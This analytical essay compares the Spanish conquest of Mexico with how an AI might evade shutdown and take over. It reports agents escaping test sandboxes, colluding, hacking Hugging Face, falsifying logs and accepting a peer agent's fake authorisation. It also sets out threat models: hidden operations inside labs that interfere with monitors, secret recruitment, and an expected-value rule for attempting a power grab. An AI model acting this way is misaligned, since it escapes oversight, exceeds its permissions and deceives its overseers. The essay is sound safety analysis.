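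If humans can monitor an AI and shut it down, they could end an attempted takeover without fighting a war. This is potentially a very large difference between conquistadors and AI systems. But Cortés also had superiors with the legal authority to stop him, and they tried. The Aztecs later came close to destroying his army. Both attempts failed, for reasons that could also defeat an attempt to shut down an AI.

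### Narváez's attempt to arrest Cortés

In March 1520 Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, whose orders Cortés had ignored, sent a relative, Pánfilo de Narváez, to bring Cortés under control. *La derrota de Narváez y la incorporación de sus hombres* (Martínez Martínez, 2020) reports that sources put the new force at 600, 900 or 1,400 men. *La expedición de Pánfilo de Narváez y la Batalla de Cempoala* (Brokmann, 2020) estimates that Narváez had three times as many Spaniards as Cortés, along with about 80 horses and 10 or 12 cannons.

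Narváez did Cortés a lot of damage at first. He told the people near the coast that Cortés was a traitor whom he had come to seize. Cortés wrote to the king that they rebelled and joined the newcomers (letter translated in Fitch (2004), *Cortés Decides to Fight Pánfilo Narváez*). Even Cempoala, Cortés's first ally, went over to Narváez. Moctezuma began to play the two Spanish captains against each other.

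The people trying to stop Cortés did not agree. The royal court in Santo Domingo had sent a judge, Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, to prevent a fight between Cortés and Narváez, but Narváez expelled him. The expulsion helped Cortés, who was bypassing the governor and asking the king to approve his conquest. Some of Narváez's men thought the country was big enough for both captains, and Narváez jailed one of them. Meanwhile, Cortés sent gold and promises into Narváez's camp.

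Cortés then marched on Cempoala with about 250 men. Local people warned Narváez, who rode out with 80 horsemen and 500 foot soldiers, found nobody, and decided that his informants had deceived him. Cortés attacked that night. A sentry reported his approach half an hour before he arrived, but Narváez was still defeated, lost an eye, and spent years in prison. By Cortés's account, in Fitch's *Cortés Defeats Narváez* (2004), he lost only two men, and the defeated soldiers promised obedience once they learned the truth about the governor. Cortés was trying to persuade the king that he was acting lawfully, so he had reason to make the battle sound like an arrest.

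Most of the defeated men joined Cortés. He gave them jewels, which annoyed his own soldiers, and promised them a share in the riches of Tenochtitlan. He also put most of their ships out of use, so they could not easily go home. Velázquez had paid for the expedition to stop Cortés, but it ended up reinforcing him.

Velázquez might have managed to arrest Cortés a year earlier, when Cortés had no treasure to give away and no city to boast about. By 1520 he had both, and the men sent to arrest him wanted a share. Officials who set out to shut down a dangerous AI could face a similar temptation. A defence ministry that took the system from its developer might decide to use it, especially during a war, and would then protect it from anyone who wanted to switch it off.

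### The flight from Tenochtitlan

The Aztecs came closer to stopping Cortés than Narváez did. After the massacre at the festival, the people of Tenochtitlan stopped bringing the Spaniards food and attacked their quarters. *La huida y la derrota* (Battcock 2020) compares accounts of the Spaniards' escape. They crept out on a rainy night and had gone some way before somebody saw them. One chronicler credits a woman fetching water with raising the alarm, and another credits a woman selling food. Francisco de Aguilar, who was among those who fled, credits a man on a roof, and he wrote that Cortés lost half his army.

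The survivors had also lost all their cannons and nearly all their crossbows. They took more than a week to reach safety, and the Aztecs harassed them all the way. But according to *La Batalla de Otumba desde la mirada estratégica* (Brokmann, 2020), the Aztecs never mobilised enough warriors for a decisive victory. Friendly towns let the column pass through the first part of the route in relative calm. On 10 or 11 July the Spaniards and their allies defeated an Aztec army blocking the road at Otumba, then entered Tlaxcalan territory. The American Historical Association notes that the Spaniards were not clearly welcome there. They complained of having to pay for food and water with the gold they had saved, until Tlaxcala's rulers arrived and matters improved.

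The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan but could not stop Tlaxcala from sheltering him while he planned the siege and built his fleet. A developer or government might similarly shut down every copy of an AI under its control, while someone who found the AI useful protected a copy running elsewhere. The danger would be greatest if people believed the first shutdown had solved the problem and stopped looking for other copies.

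### What a shutdown requires

Shutting down a misaligned AI takes five steps:

1. Someone notices that an AI is doing something wrong.
2. Investigators identify the system responsible.
3. Someone with enough authority decides to stop it.
4. Operators stop every copy.
5. The people who used the system bear the cost of doing without it.

A failure at any of the five steps is enough to leave the AI running or bring it back. If each step had a 90 percent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, a figure invented for illustration, all five would succeed only about 59 percent of the time. People may have time to try again after a failure, but the AI could use that time to gain allies or make itself harder to replace. Velázquez had no trouble with the first three steps, since he knew Cortés had disobeyed him and he wanted Cortés arrested, but he failed because he could not get his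 decision carried out.

The fifth step can determine whether anyone attempts the others. A company that pauses one product loses some income, but a hospital or army that depends on an AI could lose lives. Users who are attached to a model may also oppose its withdrawal. If two rival countries rely on similar systems, each may hesitate to shut down its own while the other's keeps running. A country that keeps its old procedures in working order can more safely shut down an AI on weak evidence.

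### A stop that worked

California went through all five steps within a week in November 2026. On 5 November three of Waymo's driverless taxis drove into a construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that on the same day Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the ban did not apply.

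The cars were unusually easy to monitor and take off the freeway. People could see what they were doing and which company ran them, and video of the second incident spread widely. The department controlled Waymo's permit, and Waymo controlled its whole fleet. Rides on city streets continued, which limited the disruption. Nothing suggests that the cars had any goal that the freeway ban would obstruct, or that they tried to get around it.

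It was also the second halt of the year. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the department noted that the problem had persisted despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents in May. The department can keep the cars off freeways until Waymo shows that it has fixed the fault. It would be harder to show that a misaligned AI had been fixed, because the system could behave well until its operators switched it back on.

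### A stop that came late

OpenAI was much slower to stop some of its own AI agents in July 2026. It was testing them on difficult cybersecurity tasks, in environments meant to keep them off the internet and separate from one another. Some agents got around both restrictions. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. They were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. As Marcus observes in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, they were not trying to take over the world.

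OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. Its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that in late May an internal team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Staff opened a security incident and closed off some of the routes the agents had used. They then resumed testing because the leaders responsible did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Within days the agents had set up another message board and broken into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

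Most of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped on 12 July, for reasons nobody has explained, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI, which developed the agents, did not know about the attack until its alarm went off on 19 July, after other agents had gained control of some of OpenAI's own computers.

Identifying the system took time too. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* reports that the company did not name its attacker. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it the next day. Until then, nobody outside OpenAI could have known which developer to ask for a shutdown.

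Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quickly isolated the weights of the unreleased model that was mainly responsible and paused training on its latest models. At the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold, which OpenAI said had significantly set back its research.

The incident gives some support to the view that monitoring will work. OpenAI already had systems that searched models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not applied them to these tests. It later found that the current version of these systems would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In early July, by contrast, testing resumed before anyone understood the problem. Outside testers found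 gaps in OpenAI's monitoring later in 2026, and OpenAI has since extended it.

A log is useful only if it is accurate and someone reads it. In the July incident, some agents tried to falsify records of their own activity and partly succeeded, though they were trying to fool the test's automatic scoring, not human investigators. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies, which it blamed on an outside evaluator's faulty setup. In September, independent researchers showed that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki in May and June, and that the edits had been publicly visible for months.

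### Whether there will be another warning

Three researchers from the evaluation group METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, gave her personal view in a blog post, writing that the incident felt more than halfway to a full takeover compared with the cheating that AI systems were known for six months earlier. She was struck by the number of agents that cooperated, how long they kept at it and their efforts to hide what they had done.

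Cotra described how a worse incident might develop. Agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and interfere with the systems meant to detect it. They could then draw newer and more capable models into the operation, while the company handed more of its work to them. Governments and armies might come to depend on AI that the hidden group controlled. She thought agents would probably be capable of the first stage within six months, a much weaker prediction than a takeover in that time. She also doubted that people would get such a clear warning again, because the agents in July had not tried very hard to hide from human investigators.

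Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, answers that the later stages would take a long time. Steckler, who has commanded a US Army company, argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly and are unlikely to hand over enough control, and that people will become more alert to AI's risks in the meantime. The reaction to the incident fits this last prediction. By mid-September, one US senator had opened an investigation into OpenAI and another had announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

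Delay helps people only if they use it to find the systems that are misbehaving. Velázquez took months to prepare his expedition against Cortés, who spent them gaining allies and gold. General alarm about AI could make governments demand better monitoring, but a particular company would not learn from it that agents were deceiving its security staff. If Cotra is right about the first stage and Steckler about the last, there could be a long period when a shutdown would still work but nobody with the authority to order one would see a reason to.

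### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could isolate the model responsible because it held the weights. Some developers publish their weights, and they cannot delete the copies other people download or cut the power to those people's computers. A government could ban possession of the weights, but it would struggle to check every computer that might hold a copy, particularly abroad.

Public weights can help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse the attack on its systems after other tools proved inadequate. Marcus notes that attackers could also use similar models and remove the safeguards meant to prevent such incidents. OpenAI expects open models to soon be as capable as the agents in the July incident.

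A developer's ability to shut down its AI therefore protects people only while the model's weights have been neither released nor stolen. If the weights of a capable misaligned model were public, people would have to defend themselves much as the Aztecs did, though with far better knowledge and with AI systems of their own. Models are easy to copy, which makes the problem worse, but the developer would be unable to shut down even a single copy in unknown hands.

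### Recruiting in secret

Cortés did not need to hide his alliances from the Aztecs, because Moctezuma could do little even if he learned that Tlaxcala had joined the Spaniards. Exposure is a greater risk for an AI that its developer can still switch off, because a single report from someone it tried to recruit could end the attempt.

Suppose the AI approaches *n* people, and each independently has a probability *p* of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is

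(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each person an AI approaches has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, then by the 69th person it is more likely than not that someone has. The AI has about a 37 percent chance of going unreported after approaching 100 people, and a 0.004 percent chance after 1,000. Even by Díaz's low count, Cortés had 24,000 allied warriors at Tenochtitlan, and an AI could not secretly assemble an army of that size if its members knew what it was planning.

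Real people would not decide independently or be equally likely to talk. An AI could choose people who already hated the authorities, or who would incriminate themselves by reporting it. But one nervous recruit might confide in several others. The authorities would also have to believe the reports. If they acted on only one report in ten, the chance that any one approach led to action would fall to 0.1 percent, and an AI that approached 1,000 people would again have about a 37 percent chance of escaping. On the day of Cortés's attack, local people correctly warned Narváez, but he dismissed the warning when he could not find the enemy.

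The calculation is less reassuring if the recruits are other AI systems. Some agents in the July incident refused to join the attack, and a few described it as unethical in their reasoning or messages. But OpenAI discovered the incident through a security alert about unusual activity, and its account does not mention any agent reporting the others to a human. Developers could give their systems a way to report other agents and train them to use it, but in a group of misaligned agents, few might want to.

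An AI whose helpers did not know its aim would face a much lower risk of exposure from each one, because they would have little to report. A faction that believed it controlled the AI might even protect it from shutdown. If the protector were strong enough, the AI would no longer need secrecy and could recruit as openly as Cortés did.

### When an AI would take the risk

An AI with goals of its own might still decide that seizing power was too risky. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that even if power would be useful to an AI, it would seek power only if it preferred its best plan for gaining power to the best thing it could do without seizing any.

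In a later essay, Carlsmith describes an employee who could steal about $10 million from her company. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, though she would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how bad failing would be, and how satisfied she is with her current job and life.

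His framework can be written as the same kind of inequality that decides whether an ally should trust a promise. Let *V* be the value of success after subtracting the AI's dislike of what it would have to do, *F* the value of failure, and *S* the value of its best alternative. If success is worth more to it than failure, an AI that maximises expected value should make the attempt only if its chance of success is greater than

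(*S* − *F*) / (*V* − *F*).

Suppose the employee values the money at 100, minus 20 because she dislikes stealing, and she values failure at 0 and her present life at 60. Stealing would be worthwhile only if her chance of success were above 75 percent, so she should stay honest. If she expected the company to dismiss her tomorrow and valued that outcome at only 5, she would need a chance of just over 6 percent.

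Reliable monitoring and shutdown make an attempt less attractive by lowering its chance of success. They deter an AI less if it expects its developer to retrain or delete it anyway, because then it has little to lose. Cortés was in this position when Narváez landed. He faced arrest and the loss of everything he had gained if he did nothing, so attacking a force three times the size of his own was less reckless than it looks.

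A developer might therefore try to make good behaviour more rewarding to an AI, for example by giving weight to some of its preferences. One commenter on Carlsmith's framework doubted that this would help much, because they expected such an AI's values to have so little in common with ours that even the best peaceful alternative would be almost worthless to it. How far that is true depends on what values training produces, and nobody can yet measure an AI's values well enough to put reliable numbers into the inequality.

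Carlsmith thinks the traditional argument for AI takeover mostly avoids these questions because it assumes an AI powerful enough to take over easily, in many different ways. Such an AI would have little reason to worry about failure, and it could choose a method it did not object to. An AI that needs human allies is by definition weaker. It has to consider that its allies might betray it, which gives people more opportunities to make the attempt not worth the risk.

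But deterrence works only on a system that judges its chances reasonably well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took serious risks trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not contain, so their scores did not improve.

### Training AI to accept human control

Carlsmith distinguishes between limiting what an AI can do and shaping what it wants. Shutdown is one way to limit what an AI can do. Developers also try to shape what models want by training them not to resist shutdown.

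Anthropic published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic gives safety this priority because its models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal reported that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

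The rule about failing a task addresses a cause of the July incident. Many of the agents were working on problems that no OpenAI model had solved, and they looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into other systems during the same test could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software.

However, a model can break a rule that appears in its own reasoning. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems outside its task, and paused. A second agent, which had no power to authorise the action, then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a deadline of six minutes. The first agent treated this message as authorisation.

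Disputes between humans could also make it harder to shut down an AI. In 1520 Cortés and Narváez each claimed to be acting for the king of Spain, and the soldiers at Cempoala ended up obeying Cortés after he won. If a company ordered its AI to keep running while a government ordered it to stop, a model trained to accept human control would still have to work out which humans were entitled to control it.

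## Having no body and depending on human hands

Cortés won at Cempoala because his men could enter Narváez's quarters at night and seize him. An AI system has no hands and cannot seize anyone. People who worry about AI takeover often argue that an AI does not need a body, though lacking one looks like a serious handicap for a would-be conqueror.

That answer is plausible if it means that an AI needs no body of its own, but false if it means that an AI could take and keep power without any people or machines to act for it. Charles V, the king Cortés wrote to, ruled Mexico for more than thirty years without crossing the Atlantic, but he needed people there to carry out his orders.

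### What bodies did for the conquistadors

Having bodies caused the Spaniards a lot of trouble. They had to cross an ocean before they could begin. In Tenochtitlan they relied on the inhabitants for food, until the inhabitants stopped bringing it. Many Spaniards died in the fighting, and the Aztecs sacrificed some of those they captured. An AI can work in a distant country without a voyage, and nobody can starve it, wound it or sacrifice it.

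The Spaniards could do physical things that an AI cannot do alone. Pizarro's men kept Atahualpa prisoner for eight months. An AI could write the ransom demand for a captured emperor, but it would need people to guard him. It would also need people to occupy a town or repair the power line to its computers. Sharing the danger probably helped the Spaniards with their allies too. The Tlaxcalans could see that Spaniards would die beside them if the campaign failed, whereas an AI's allies would take the physical risks alone.

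The conquistadors' bodies therefore helped bring about the conquests, and an AI's lack of a body matters unless other people's bodies are a good substitute. The war in Mexico suggests they can be. Cortés left most of the physical work, including most of the fighting, to native people. The Spaniards did a small share themselves, though some of it, such as charging on horseback or guarding a royal hostage, was hard to delegate.

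An AI also has a body of sorts. It runs on chips in buildings that need electricity and cooling, and people now own, guard and repair all of these. They could cut the power if they knew they should. People also make the replacement parts. TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, is a Taiwanese company with more than 70,000 employees. At the start of a takeover, an AI would depend on people much as Cortés depended on his hosts in late 1519, when he lived in their city and ate their food.

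### Steckler's argument from the armed forces

Steckler, the former company commander who expects armies to adopt AI slowly, thinks writers on AI risk underestimate how hard it would be for an AI to go from hacking computers to defeating armies. He assumes for the sake of argument that an AI might want military power, and considers how it could get it.

- It could take over existing weapons. In the version of the story he finds most common, these are drones and other systems that armed forces have built themselves and handed over to AI.
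- It could build its own weapons, either in automated factories or by persuading enough people to make them.
- It could get armed forces not to fight, by threatening or persuading their leaders, or by controlling something so dangerous that people would not risk resisting. His example is the American nuclear arsenal.

Most of his evidence concerns existing weapons. The United States has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, in some 80 countries and territories. It has thousands of fighters and bombers, hundreds of warships, thousands of tanks and artillery pieces, and millions of small arms. People operate most of this equipment, keep it physically secure and keep it off the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even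 if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid.

Drones also depend on people. According to Steckler, human pilots still fly most of the drones that armed forces call "AI-enabled", and the AI in them is narrow software, not a general-purpose model. People also have to launch them. A soldier switches on a small drone by hand, and a crew loads a larger one onto a catapult.

An AI could take over the American arsenal only if the military first replaced much of it with technology that does not yet exist, and Steckler doubts this would happen quickly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019.

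Steckler accepts that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but argues that takeover is unlikely because so many unlikely things would have to happen together. Suppose one route to military power has five obstacles, and an AI has an even chance of getting past each. It would succeed about 3 percent of the time. But an AI that failed on one route could try another, and with three such independent routes it would have about a 9 percent chance of succeeding on at least one. The obstacles are also probably not independent, since an AI that had gained influence over a government could use that influence to speed up the purchase of drones.

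His picture of armies that still do things by hand can be right even if AI already helps direct weapons. *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Jacobin's interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, opens with the magazine's warning that AI increasingly directs weapons with minimal human oversight and is already killing people. A crew can load and fire a gun by hand at a target that software has chosen, so an AI could influence where the shells land even if the gun has no connection to the internet.

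### Kaveh's argument from supply chains

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026) accepts that machines could one day be better than the best humans at everything. He objects more broadly that predictions of human extinction describe the computer science at great length and then cover the killing in a few vague paragraphs.

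Kaveh's main example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. In its worst ending, a superintelligent system kills everyone in 2030, once its factories and solar panels have spread so far that people are in the way. Kaveh thinks this treats the physical world as if it could be hacked like a computer. A machine civilisation would need enormous amounts of material, and moving it around the world would take a long time. A coordinated attack on every continent would need preparations that somebody would notice.

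Kaveh also rejects a common comparison with chess, where you can be confident of losing to a much better player without knowing which moves will beat you. He thinks this reasoning fails outside the game because intelligence does not remove physical bottlenecks. For example, a better plan can reduce the number of journeys a cargo ship has to make, but the ship still has to make the rest.

Kokotajlo discussed this kind of friction on the 80,000 Hours podcast. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that regulation, lobbying and people's slowness to adopt new tools would delay a robot economy. He agreed that they would delay it enormously, and said this was why the transformation took a whole year in *AI 2027*. He and his colleagues started with how fast countries converted their economies in the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making bombers, and guessed that superintelligent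 managers could do it about five times faster.

The wartime record is evidence that factories can change what they make within a few years, but the factor of five is much less certain. Kokotajlo reasons that the best industrialists build perhaps twice as fast as other very capable ones, so human ability has not reached a natural limit, and a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast again. This comparison covers only delays caused by management. It does not show how much the slowest physical steps, such as opening a mine, would speed up under better management.

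Kaveh's argument is about extinction, though, and an AI could take over without killing everyone. Cortés took over an economy in Mexico whose farmers and porters were already at work, so he did not have to build a new one before he could rule. An AI that gained power through human allies could likewise leave the world's miners, sailors and electricians in their jobs. Kaveh's argument would then apply much less to an AI that ruled through people than to one that tried to do without them early on.

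### What each side has to assume

Steckler wrote his essay in response to Ajeya Cotra's suggestion that governments and armies may come to depend on AI systems, which could then seize military power. He also cites versions of this scenario from the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Carl Shulman. In this scenario, people would hand over the controls themselves for fear that a rival country would otherwise get ahead, so an AI would not have to break into two million soldiers' equipment.

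The pace of military change therefore matters a lot, and Steckler's examples come mostly from institutions that were not fighting for survival. In the same interview, Kokotajlo pointed to Ukraine, which makes several million drones a year and, he guessed, made only a few hundred a year when the war began. Even if his guess is far too low, Ukraine adopted a new weapon much faster than the Pentagon gave up floppy disks. But most of those drones need human pilots, so the increase in production is weak evidence of how quickly an army would give up human control.

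Cotra has to assume that people would depend on AI very heavily. An army that uses AI to plan its supplies might fight badly if it had to switch the AI off, but its soldiers would still hold the weapons and could still fight. The AI would have power over the army only if people couldn't manage without it or weren't willing to try.

Steckler has to assume that the people who operate the weapons will not use them for the AI. His figures show that an AI would struggle to defeat the US armed forces by remote control, but they do not rule out soldiers taking its side. Two million troops are an obstacle to an AI only if they oppose it. If their commanders trust its advice, or if it advises the faction they fight for, those troops substitute for the body it lacks. The closest case in his list of routes is leaders ordering their forces to stand down, but Tlaxcala went further and sent its warriors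 to fight for Cortés.

Military coups show that someone can turn an army against a government without replacing any of the army's equipment. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares a sudden AI takeover to the coup in Chile on 11 September 1973. President Salvador Allende's coalition had won 44 percent of the vote that March, up from 36 percent in 1970, but the armed forces still overthrew him, and military rule lasted 17 years. Chin notes that humans carried out the whole coup, but thinks an AI could conceivably organise a similar one by coordinating people remotely.

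An AI would lack the Chilean commanders' recognised rank and their ability to give orders face to face, so it would have to work through officers like them. After the coup, those officers would command the soldiers and could keep the government for themselves, treating the AI as a tool they no longer needed. The AI could rely on them only if they still depended on it, for instance because their opponents were strong or because nobody else could run their supply system.

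### People who already take instructions from AI

Outside armies, AI systems already get people to do physical tasks for them, though on a small scale. In the interview, Kokotajlo described how a superintelligence might start building an industrial economy before it had many robots. It would pay millions of people to work in special economic zones. They would need no knowledge of construction, because the AI would watch through their phones and tell them where each part went.

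The programmer Jeff Kaufman expects something like this to become common much sooner. In *Teleoperated Humans*, Kaufman (2026) calls it "teleoperating" people, a word normally used for controlling a machine from a distance. His example is satellite navigation, which tells drivers where to turn while they handle the steering and the traffic.

Kaufman's own case was harder. He wanted to put a music program he had written into Apple's Mac App Store, which he had never done before, and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to guide him. The agent worked out the steps, changed the program to meet Apple's restrictions and told him which buttons to click. He did the jobs it could not do, which were recording a video of himself whistling into the program, registering as a developer in his own name, and improving the description. Apple accepted the program on the first attempt, without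 comments. Kaufman found the work fairly mindless, and watched just closely enough to avoid doing anything stupid. He expects people to stop watching even that closely as the systems improve.

Only the whistling needed a body, so this example is weak evidence about heavier work. Kaufman predicts that novices with cameras in their glasses could do much of what skilled tradespeople do, if the movements are simple and nothing depends on split-second timing. He expects this to happen first in heating and air conditioning repair, which often requires no licence, then in electrical work, and much later in surgery. He thinks this would be bad overall, mainly because it would speed up AI progress and leave society less time to prepare.

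Kaufman had chosen the goal and was using the AI to reach it. Other people accept work from AI agents they have never dealt with before. Pereira (2026), in *RentAHuman.ai*, described a new website where AI agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world. RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles from over 100 countries. Its suggested jobs include inspecting a shopfront, collecting a package, photographing an event and displaying a sign on a busy corner. The customer sets a budget, people nearby apply, and the site holds the payment until it is due.

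The profiles show that an AI with money would not need to persuade anyone of a cause to have a package moved across a city. But their number does not measure how many of these people would turn up, or how many jobs AI agents have paid for. Humans can also post tasks on the site.

An AI that hires strangers has trouble checking their work. Cortés's shipwright could inspect the timber the Tlaxcalans had cut. An AI that pays someone to inspect a building may receive only a photograph, which could be of a different building or a year old. It could hire another person to check, but that costs more and gives one more person a chance to ask what the job is for.

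Poor judgement has been a problem too. In 2025 Anthropic published the results of *Project Vend*, an experiment in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock and set the prices. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves when asked, but the model still lost money. It sold some goods below cost and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Models have become much more capable since then, so the losses are weak evidence of how a current system would manage a shop.

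None of these helpers did anything dangerous, and few had a reason to refuse. To get people to fight, an AI would need allies who had their own reasons to fight.

### Who is still needed after victory

The Spaniards still needed the people they had conquered. The crown rewarded many conquistadors with *encomiendas*, rights to the tribute and labour of particular native communities, so their wealth depended on what those communities could produce. In Peru, the colonial government adapted an Inca system of compulsory service to send thousands of men a year to the silver mines at Potosí.

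This gave the conquered some value to their rulers and gave the crown a practical reason to listen when reformers warned that settlers were destroying the population. In 1542 Charles V issued laws to restrict *encomiendas*. Settlers in Peru rebelled against the laws and killed his viceroy.

But being useful did little to protect native people. On the Caribbean islands, overwork, violence and disease killed most of them within a few decades, and the settlers replaced them with enslaved Africans. In Mexico and Peru, Spaniards relied on native labour for almost three centuries, but this dependence did not let native people take back power. If everyone had stopped work at once, the colonies would have collapsed, but anyone who stopped alone could expect punishment.

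An AI that ruled through human workers would be vulnerable to the same kind of strike. The takeover would be incomplete if humans could still take back power, which would depend on whether enough of them could agree to act together. An AI that controlled their communications could make such agreement difficult, as it could for the officers of a faction that had come to depend on the AI.

Spanish settlers could replace one group of workers only with other people, whereas an AI might later replace its human workers with machines. According to Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, the writer Gregory Stock thinks this need not worry us, because people are incredibly useful and a future AI would have no need to get rid of them. Their usefulness is a good reason for an AI to keep people alive, but only until robots can do the same work for less.

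The pseudonymous writer cousin_it (2026), in *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, calls it a fallacy to expect that an AI economy will need humans at least as customers. Lions would eat any amount of food you gave them, but feeding them is pointless if you want something in return. AI companies could consume energy, do jobs for one another and use the proceeds to grow, without any human involvement. The writer also imagines an animal offering a factory owner a bundle of twigs to leave the local water supply alone. The owner refuses because the factory can use the water to make something worth more than the twigs.

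People could lose their value to an AI even if they could still work, because workers need food, land and energy. Once an AI could get more from those resources by giving them to machines, it would have no economic reason to leave them to people, though it might have other reasons, such as caring about people. The Spanish settlers could not choose between human workers and machines in this way, because every worker they could find needed food.

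### Robots in 2026

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, "In the future, whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans." He was describing a time when a few companies' systems would be far more capable than any person and would have robots to act for them. The statement is not true of any AI today.

De La Cruz reported in *Present-Day Developments* (August 2026) that a woman in San Francisco had tried a humanoid housekeeper from the company Tau Robotics, at $30 an hour. She thought it did a solid job, but a person was controlling it remotely. If a robot can clean a home well under human control, its limbs and motors are good enough for the work, and it lacks the ability to control them itself. Kokotajlo expects superintelligent systems to supply that ability, and says it does not seem out of reach to connect existing prototypes to a data centre and have AI direct their arms.

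Robots still have to learn from people. Komando's *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (2026) explains that robots cannot learn hand movements from the internet, so companies buy video from people who wear cameras while they work. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* describes a similar arrangement, in which customers get free repairs and the lab gets recordings from wearable sensors. These projects suggest that developers want robots to do skilled trades as well as housework, but do not yet have the data they need.

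Even if robots were better controlled, there would still be too few of them. Kokotajlo imagines that a rich AI company would buy car factories and convert them to make robots, which would help build more factories. He thinks a fully automated economy could in principle double in size every few weeks, since grass does, but he does not expect it to start that fast.

Suppose an AI had a million robots, each as capable as a human worker. To replace all of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers, it would have to double that number about twelve times. This would take twelve years at one doubling a year, or about eight months at one every three weeks. But the AI could stop needing people much sooner, once it had replaced the workers who kept its own computers, power stations, mines and factories running. If there were 100 million such workers, about seven doublings would be enough. This calculation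 assumes robots that can do such work unaided, but the Tau housekeeper still needed a person to operate it when cleaning a home.

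## Copying, speed and acting in many places at once

An AI without robots could still multiply as software, because a new copy of a model needs only room on suitable chips, not the metal, motors and factory time that a robot takes. The conquistadors, by contrast, could replace a dead Spaniard only when another ship arrived. Cortés's largest single group of replacements was the soldiers of Narváez, who had originally come to arrest him.

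### Malintzin and the interpreters

Interpreters were even harder to replace than soldiers. In 1519 the Maya of Tabasco, on the Gulf coast, lost a battle to the Spaniards and gave them twenty women. One was Malintzin, whom Mexicans now usually call La Malinche. She had grown up speaking Nahuatl and learned Maya while enslaved on the coast. At first she needed Gerónimo de Aguilar to translate between Maya and Spanish for Cortés, but she soon learned Spanish and no longer needed him.

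Cortés had no other interpreter as good as Malintzin, though a Spanish page picked up some Nahuatl. He could therefore conduct only about one serious negotiation at a time, and only where she was. Díaz wrote that native people called Cortés "Malinche" because she was always beside him.

Pizarro relied on young interpreters whom the Spaniards had carried off from the coast of Peru on an earlier voyage. Some chroniclers accused one of them, Felipillo, of deliberately mistranslating Atahualpa's words to get him killed. The accusation may be false, but Pizarro knew no Quechua, the Incas' main language, so he could not have checked the translation.

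An AI can hold many conversations at once, each in the other side's language. One copy could bargain with a government while others talked to its generals, its creditors and its opponents.

Having so few interpreters gave the Spaniards some protection, because the Aztecs could hardly make a secret offer to a discontented Spaniard when they needed Malintzin to translate it. People can talk to any copy of an AI they have access to, so they could question many copies separately and compare the answers.

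### Deputies and shared lessons

Cortés also had to trust deputies. Pedro de Alvarado, whom he left in charge of Tenochtitlan in 1520, ordered the massacre that turned the city against the Spaniards. An AI could leave a copy of itself in charge, with the same skills and probably much the same judgement. But Alvarado said he had expected an attack, and a copy that received the same alarming reports might also have struck first.

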